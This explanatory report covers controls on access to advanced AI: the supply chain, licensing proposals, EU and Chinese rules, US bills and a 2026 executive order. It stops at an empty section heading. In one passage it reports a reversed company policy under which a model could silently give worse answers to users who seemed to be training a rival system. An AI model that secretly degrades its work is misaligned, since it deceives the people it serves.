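# Controls on access to advanced AI: licensing, monitoring, rules of use, and who benefits

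## What access to advanced AI means and who can restrict it

Access to advanced AI is the ability to build, obtain or use the most capable AI systems. Access controls are rules or technical measures that determine who may build, obtain or use an AI system, and on what terms. For example, a government may forbid the sale of AI chips to another country. A company may offer a new model only to customers it has vetted, or ask for proof of identity before it switches on a sensitive feature. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, because the skills that help a chemist find a medicine or an engineer repair software can also help someone make a poison or break into a bank. Supporters of controls want to keep those skills away from people who would misuse them, while critics worry about the governments and companies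 that would control access.

Companies have restricted access to their models since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages so that outsiders could study each version before the next came out. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the vetted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 as more a consolidation of that practice than a break with it. Governments have since become more involved, especially in the United States, where officials asked in June 2026 to see new models before anyone else.

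### From chip to application

A chatbot on a phone depends on a chain of suppliers, and each supplier can withhold something the next one needs.

Access to advanced AI depends first on specialised processors, which frontier developers buy by the tens of thousands. The chip company chooses its customers, but the government of the country where it operates can overrule that choice with an export control, a legal limit on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

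Developers without data centres of their own rent computing power, or compute, from cloud companies. Compute is usually measured in operations (FLOP). A cloud company can refuse a customer for commercial reasons, and a law can require it to identify customers before serving them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) points out that many leading industry research groups belong to the big cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) or have partnerships with one. A newcomer may therefore have to rent from a rival or a rival's partner.

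The next stage is training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. A state can refuse access at this stage by requiring official permission for large training runs, but in practice cost has kept out far more people than officials have. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter by compute for their period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, industry laboratories alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Those counts are old, and training has become more expensive since. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new version of a frontier model in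 the billions of dollars. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is promoting his own proposal for a publicly supported research commons, but costs have clearly risen.

Training produces the weights, a file holding the model's trained parameters. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer can keep the file secret, give it to approved researchers, or publish it, which makes the system an open-weight model. Publication can't be undone, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Restricted weights can also leak, and others can rebuild withheld code. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and how the file leaked to the public about a week later.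 The paper also describes a Google team that published a technique for cloning styles in AI images but withheld the code, which one person rebuilt in 11 days.

Most people never handle a model's weights but use a hosted service. The model runs on servers operated by the developer or a partner, and customers send it requests over the internet through a chat window or their own software. This is the easiest form of access to restrict, because the operator can block one user, one country or everybody within hours. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, the company found the order so awkward to apply that it switched them off for all customers. An operator can also restrict access partially, in ways that are hard to notice. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic drew criticism for a policy under which its product could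 silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy.

The last link is the finished application, such as a coding assistant, a hospital's note-taking tool or a translation app. Its maker can also refuse users, and an employer or school can block it. But the maker usually depends on someone else's hosted model, and therefore on every supplier behind that model. A refusal at any link cuts off everything after it. Open weights are the exception, because a firm that has downloaded a model needs compute to keep running it but no further permission from its developer.

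The depth of access also varies by applicant. RUSI distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and security researchers who want to find and fix flaws in their own systems. An ordinary subscription may be of little use to an evaluator, who may need a version of the model without guardrails. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks them to give evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase.

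### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that widen access often say they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found four different aims under that phrase.

Widening access to AI can mean making it easier for many kinds of people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet connections. It can also mean involving more people in designing and building the systems. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model in 46 languages, with money from the French government. A third meaning is sharing profits more widely, through taxation, philanthropy or schemes such as the proposed Windfall Clause. A company that signed the clause would commit to giving away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction, say 1%, of the world's economic output. Wider access can also mean giving ordinary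 people, or assemblies drawn by lot to represent them, more influence over whether, how and by whom AI is built and used.

A single policy can advance one of these and set back another. When a company gives away a chatbot to anyone with a phone, use widens at once, and someone who could never afford a lawyer can now draft a formal complaint. Development does not widen, because the weights stay on the company's servers, where users cannot study or change them. It may well narrow, because only the company learns from how a large public uses and misuses the chatbot, and a start-up has to charge for something its rival gives away. Any profits from advertising or paid upgrades also go to the company. The company alone decides what the chatbot will refuse to discuss, which countries it serves and when the free version ends.

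Publishing a model's weights reverses several of these effects, but not the last. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended open release by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control the technology. Seger and colleagues note that this leaves open who should make such an important decision. A company that publishes a model makes the decision for everyone and cannot reverse it.

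They rank a say in decisions above wider use, development and profit-sharing, which they consider good when the people affected want them. Those people may reasonably prefer restriction, as they do with some medicines and with laboratories that handle dangerous material. Restricting use can also leave the benefits widely shared. For example, a few licensed researchers could use a risky drug-discovery system, and the resulting drugs could be available to the whole public.

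That seems right as a principle, but it supports actual controls less than it may appear to. Voters might have chosen a limit that a ministry adopts on secret criteria or a company adopts alone, but that possibility doesn't give the limit democratic legitimacy. Ordinary democratic processes also apply only within a country's borders, as Seger and colleagues concede, while a decision about a frontier model affects users everywhere.

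### Five kinds of control

Most of the measures that governments and companies now use, or propose, fall under five headings.

- Licensing makes it unlawful to build or release certain models without official permission, the licence; an arrangement that works as a required permission although no law calls it one is a de facto licence.
- Compute monitoring means keeping track of who buys or rents large amounts of computing power, often with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.
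- Usage mandates are binding conditions on how people may use or supply an AI system, such as customer identity checks, the keeping of logs or limits on purpose.
- Trusted access is early or fuller access to a model that a developer gives only to selected, vetted recipients.
- Limits by country bar the supply of chips, models or services to particular countries or to foreign nationals, chiefly through export controls.

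Controls on AI access apply at different points. Compute monitoring tracks chips and cloud computing but reveals little about what happens in a chat window. Usage mandates and trusted access work best on hosted services, where an operator can enforce them on each request. Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments can still punish users for what they do with them, but can't cut off access by shutting down a central server.

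### Exclusion without a rule

Many people lack access to advanced AI even though nobody has forbidden them to use it. Asking what would have to change for a person to gain access helps identify what is keeping them out. An engineer whose country is under an export control needs a foreign government to change its decision, and a customer whom a company declines to serve needs that company to change its policy. A villager without electricity needs a power line, and repealing every access control would not give her access.

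Price is the most visible of these barriers, since AI companies generally keep their stronger tools for paying customers. Lack of infrastructure shuts out more people altogether. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, management and institutions as barriers, alongside shortages of electricity, connections and skills. It advises poorer countries to adapt cheap, task-specific systems to local needs and leave frontier models to others. A government that takes this advice loses less from a foreign limit on frontier models than the limit's critics might suppose.

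Language is a separate barrier. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train on, Microsoft found lower use even after adjusting for national income and internet access. Performance in a language can improve quickly. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023; a year and a half later, GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) connects such gains with the spread of AI in Asia, and notes that use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which handled Korean much better. The evidence for this connection is mostly that use rose after the models improved, but GPT-5 was better at many things besides Korean, and Microsoft also credits national policy for some of the growth in Japan.

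### Who uses AI in 2026

The broadest comparison between countries also comes from Microsoft. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates are based on anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own products, corrected for differences in devices and mobile use. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from a September report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) on Microsoft's latest update. "Global North" here means the rich industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and "Global South" means developing countries.

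| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Northern use was 1.75 times southern use in the first half of 2025 and 1.78 times a year later, so use has grown at nearly the same rate in both regions, from a much lower starting point in the South.

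Much of the North–South gap in everyday AI use comes from the barriers described in the previous section. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the Global North have internet access and 70.1% have basic digital skills, compared with 65.7% and 48.2% in the Global South. Dividing the first-quarter usage figures by the skills figures gives about 39 AI users for every 100 digitally skilled people in the North and 32 in the South. This reduces the North's lead from nearly 80% to a little over 20%. The calculation is rough, because the usage figures cover only people of working age and digital skills are correlated with income and schooling. Still, it suggests that lifting every legal limit on AI would leave most of the gap in place.

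AI use varies far more between individual countries than between the two regions. The United Arab Emirates led in the second quarter with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, then Ireland, France and Norway, all just under 50%. South Korea reached 40.6%, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. Although the companies behind the strongest models are based in the United States, the country ranked 21st with 33.0%, and Japan had 24.7%, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Thailand had 13.4%. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between use and GDP. Use drops sharply below $20,000 of GDP per head, and some of the poorest countries have rates below 10%. Above that level, income explains less. Spain, for example, is at 45.1%, well ahead of the richer United States.

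These numbers are useful as a baseline for judging access controls because the second quarter ended 18 days after the American order of June 12, so almost all of the data predates it. But a person who put one question to a free chatbot in April counts the same as a programmer who ran the best paid model all day. A control could therefore take the strongest models away from a whole country without changing its share, if people there moved to an older or open-weight system. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. American limits by country restrict access most in those same places.

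## Licences for building and releasing AI models

A licence is official permission to do something that is otherwise unlawful. Licences for AI could cover training a model, releasing it or running the data centre that trains it, and could apply to a single model or to the company that makes it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on aircraft regulation, calls the licensing of single products "approval regulation". Under this system, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

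Under a licensing rule, a developer may not release a finished model until the government approves. People often use the word "licensing" for weaker duties too, which let the developer release the model without waiting for approval. A registration rule requires the developer to enter its name on an official list before release. A notification rule requires it to tell an agency about certain events, such as a very large training run or a serious accident. Mandatory testing requires it to run tests, or to let someone else run them, but bad results do not by themselves stop the release.

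Under a power to recall or halt AI models, developers can release what they like until an official orders them to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, takes this approach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such a power burdens careful developers very little, but officials have to notice the danger before they can act. It is also nearly useless against open-weight models, for which any check has to come before publication.

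A veto falls between a recall and a licence. Under a veto, a developer may lawfully release a model unless an official forbids it in advance. Several of the laws and bills below create vetoes, though their critics call them licences.

### The parts of a licence

Who needs a licence depends on what triggers the requirement, which can be a compute threshold, a capability found in testing, the size of the company, or a particular step in the work. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguished three steps at which a government could require a licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would need one to train a model there, and OpenAI would need another before offering the model to customers. Requiring a licence only for the last step is simpler, but it would not guard against theft of the model from a badly secured data centre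 during training.

Small developers usually prefer a revenue threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026, counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The draft reserved some duties for "large" developers with more than $500 million, according to ArcaMax. Such a rule would exempt start-ups whatever they build, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory, but it may also cover harmless models, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main difficulties of its own scheme.

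A licensing law also needs a standard that models must meet. Aircraft regulators can draw on decades of crashes when they decide how strong a wing must be, but nobody has a comparable record for general-purpose AI. *Certified Safe* treats choosing the requirements and designing experiments to show that a model meets them as two separate unsolved problems, and Smith wrote that the science of evaluating AI was "very much in its infancy". The tests have improved since 2024, but there is still no agreement on which results would show that a model is safe to release. Until there is, a licensing law has to leave much to an official's judgement. That favours large developers, which can afford lawyers and former officials to explain their models to the regulator. A precise standard would be fairer to newcomers, although every company would also know exactly which tests to train for.

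The third part is evidence, and the main question is who produces it. In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid medicine for children's throat infections after its own laboratory had tested only the flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The law that followed required companies to submit evidence of safety but let them gather it themselves. *Certified Safe* presents the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a better model, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A regulator that knows less than the company it supervises is tempted to delegate in this way, and the gap in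 knowledge is probably wider in AI.

Smith considered three candidates to make licensing decisions: the Commerce Department, which already handled chip export controls; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new agency. The choice of department may matter less than its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan for a release gate run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. It concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An office with too few testers will either approve models without proper checks or delay them. The Institute also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more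 independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to supervise.

A deadline determines what happens if the office falls behind. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a new drug, and if the agency did nothing, the maker could start selling it. By the test given above, the agency had a veto. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve each new drug before it could be sold, which turned the veto into a licence. Six months is a short wait for a medicine that doctors may prescribe for decades, but a very long one for an AI model, which may have a better successor by then. Waiting also hurts a start-up with a single product much more than a company that can go on selling last year's model.

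The last part of a licence is the appeal process. A refused applicant needs reasons, an independent review of them, and a decision while the model is still worth releasing. Large companies can afford to sue, and officials know it. A small developer facing two years in court is more likely to drop the model or sell it to a larger company. A cheap, quick appeal is therefore one of the few parts of a licence that helps small developers more than large ones, but proposals for AI licensing tend to cover it in the least detail.

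### From Altman's testimony to a staged scheme

Licensing became a serious proposal on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman suggested a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Leaders of young industries rarely ask to be licensed, and many people suspected Altman of trying to keep competitors out.

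The fullest argument came that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate by ordinary means. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. And models spread quickly, through publication, theft or imitation. The group, which included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that government develop safety standards, require developers to register and report to keep officials informed, and then choose a way to enforce the standards. The options for enforcement were voluntary certification, fines by a supervisory authority, and licensing, the strictest. Unlike fines, licensing lets officials act before a violation occurs.

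The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and that applying it to the models of the time could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further in September 2023, when they published a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models.

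*Certified Safe* supplied the details of the procedure a year later. A developer that plans to train a model using compute above a set threshold first applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during training, and shows that agreed security measures are in place. During training, which is observed, the regulator and the developer draw up a Certification Basis, a list of requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of lawful use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

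The scheme delays release less than a single check at the end would, because most of the arguing happens while the model is still being trained. But it requires months of close contact between the regulator and each applicant, which gives companies that have negotiated over earlier models an advantage over those building their first.

*Certified Safe* names "unsanctioned deployment" as the first challenge. A developer that fails to get a licence, or never applies, can still use its model internally. If a company's most valuable use of a model is to write its own software and do its own research, this loophole is more serious than it may have seemed when the proposal appeared. A licence that covers only public release would then restrict everyone except the developer.

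By then the companies' support was fading. *Certified Safe* still listed Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the public supporters of approval regulation, but Altman told another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider shift from licensing towards rules that require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

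This history is some evidence against the theory that big companies promoted licensing to shut out rivals. If licences were a good barrier, the companies should have kept asking for them. But their interests may have changed, because a rule that sounded abstract in 2023 could delay a product worth billions by 2025.

In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would ban the sale of advanced AI systems in interstate or foreign commerce until they met the bill's safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the Energy Department would run the tests and could examine a model's training data and weights. The bill's text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets out purposes more modest than the ban, mainly to give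 Congress test results on which it could base later oversight.

### What Europe and China already require

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models. A developer whose training run passes a compute threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. The law presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

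The Commission exercises its powers afterwards, through its AI Office. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

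The European regime combines notification, mandatory testing and a power to recall. It is fairly lenient on small developers because few of them train anything near the threshold, but its penalties are less lenient. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so any company with turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and developers can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026, and developers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

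China in effect licenses some generative AI services, although Chinese law calls the process a filing. Rules that took effect in August 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the application and test the service, and providers generally wait for the result before launching it.

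The standard, a technical document that Chinese authorities published in February 2024, is unusually concrete. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. They must also keep a list of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. To stop providers from passing by refusing everything, a further test limits refusals of harmless questions to 5%. Applicants can run these tests themselves and know roughly whether they would pass, which developers could not do under most American proposals. However, the first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass every political question and still help someone make a weapon.

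The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Makers of apps built on a model that has already been through the process only have to register with a local office, and 105 had done so by the end of 2024. So the Chinese system has not limited the market to a handful of companies, though it does push small firms towards building on another company's approved model. It does not cover models that companies develop for internal use or for customers abroad.

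### Three bills in Congress

No American statute requires a licence for an AI model, but three bills had come close by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

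The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, whose core comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft of June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, noted that it was introduced on July 23, only seven weeks after the draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and calls the bill a national, risk-based framework. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explained that the original bill's duties, including independent audits and incident reports, varied with the size of the developer. The original would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised it. Representative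 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since proposed a revised bill that would not override state laws in this way. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it.

The other two are newer. In September, Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for a legal requirement to place independent monitors inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

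| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Frontier models; the July version scaled duties to the developer's size | Release of an advanced model | Use of a frontier model inside the company, or release outside it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the company |
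| Who decides | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, with government-set safety standards |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders to halt |
| Type of control | Testing with a veto | Licence | Binding standards with a veto |

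Of the three bills, only MONITOR would create a licence in the strict sense. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice rests partly on Executive Order 14409, which describes its review of new models as voluntary. Under MONITOR, a slow regulator would delay releases. Under the other two bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the government has to act to stop a release, so a slow regulator would let models through.

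Even so, Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three, and they have a point, because a strict licensing requirement does little good if its tests are weak. SAFE would place government testers inside companies and have them examine each model before the company uses it internally, which addresses the loophole identified in *Certified Safe*. CAISI could also require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This power would apply during research, earlier than any release licence. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and promises due process, and Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

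The bill's weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would receive the emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the testing regime would begin in mid-2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards meant to establish which models should be halted. Developers would face the broadest official discretion while the fewest rules were in force, and a company on bad terms with the administration might fear this discretion more than having to get a licence.

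For small developers, the choice of tester could matter as much as the power to block a release. If developers have to pay private verification organisations a fixed fee, it will take a bigger share of a small budget. Government evaluators cost an applicant less, but there won't be enough of them for every company, so they will probably go to the largest first. That would suit newcomers under a veto, but under a licence they could wait longest for approval.

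None of the three is law, and only SAFE has support from both parties, with one Republican backing it. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict rules, regard that as a start.

### Can a licence be enforced?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered Altman within weeks. Their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) argues that the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to keep that ability away from criminals must eventually police a very large number of developers, in every country. Its other main argument is that licensing would leave fewer companies making models, which is itself a danger. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw in it exposes them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, as email providers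 do with spam filters.

Supporters reply that a licence for frontier models does not need to reach everyone. *Certified Safe* points out that the investment required keeps the pool of developers small, and the Institute for Security and Technology still counted roughly five frontier laboratories in 2026. Officials can keep track of five companies, which answers the claim about feasibility, at least for the newest models in one country, but not the claim about falling costs. A laboratory with a smaller budget will later be able to do whatever a licensed one can do this year, perhaps in a country that has no licences, where it would not have to ask an American regulator for permission.

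So a licence can provide time to prepare, but the value of that time depends on whether someone uses it. A software company with three months' warning can repair the flaws a new model finds. Three months' warning of a model that helps people design a pathogen would achieve much less, because there may be nothing to repair. This also weakens the spam-filter analogy, which works best where defenders can update their systems as fast as attackers change theirs.

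The argument about concentration is harder to dismiss, and some supporters of licensing accept part of it. Smith warned that excessively complex rules "could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". Exempting small developers helps them only until they grow past the threshold. They must then comply with all the rules at once, just as they first become serious competitors.

### Is a licence to publish a prior restraint?

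A prior restraint is a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak or publish. American courts are much less willing to accept such rules than punishment after the fact. If publishing a model's weights is speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated such software as a munition and required an export licence, so Bernstein sued. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. It also found that the export rules gave officials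 almost unlimited discretion, without firm time limits or adequate court review.

This case did not settle whether the government can require licences for open-weight models, though opponents of such licences often cite it as if it had. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. The panel had also stressed that its decision was narrow. The decision covered source code, which people write and read, and left open whether the same protection extends to the machine-readable version of a program.

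Model weights look more like machine-readable code. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote and that hardly anyone can interpret by reading them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein relied on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) to argue that weights are mostly functional and seldom expressive. He concluded that the government may regulate their distribution much as it regulates other tools. Opponents can answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is a normal part of scientific exchange. They can also argue that the text a model produces is speech even if its weights are not. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept that argument in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the ruling came at an early stage and does not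 bind other courts.

Even if model weights count as speech, some licences for them could be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed prior review only if the censor decides quickly, takes the matter to court and carries the burden of proof there. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court required less of permit systems that do not consider what people say, though it still expected clear standards and access to a judge. A licence for AI weights does not fit neatly under either case. A compute threshold is unrelated to content, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is about content. Product licensing also normally requires the applicant to prove safety, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor.

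The free-speech objection makes the standard for approval, the deadline for a decision and the right of appeal more important. An approval requirement like MONITOR's would be most open to challenge if it let officials delay a publication indefinitely or refuse it on vague grounds. The objection is also stronger for some developers than for others. A university group that wants to publish weights with a research paper can plausibly claim that doing so is speech. A company that sells access to a hosted model has a weaker claim, because it is running a commercial service and courts have long allowed governments to license those.

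## When a voluntary government review works as a licence

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and OpenAI kept a new model from the general public until officials agreed to its release. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the government called its review of new models voluntary. Whether the review worked as a licence depends on whether a developer could refuse it without penalty, find out what standard its model had to meet, and appeal to someone other than the officials who had stopped the model.

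### What Executive Order 14409 provides

American officials were already testing some unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

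President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft gave it 90 days, but Trump rejected that draft for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

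Under section 3(a), officials must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a developer has no right to see the test. The clause covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

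Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release. A developer that followed the order could therefore wait much longer than a month to sell its model. The order also has no provision for a review that is unfinished on the thirtieth day. The Brennan Center thought that a developer could apparently go ahead at that point, but would know that it risked legal and financial retaliation.

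Section 3(c), the disclaimer, states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Section 3 therefore gives officials no new licensing power, but they can still use any power they already have under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing power under another law.

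### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

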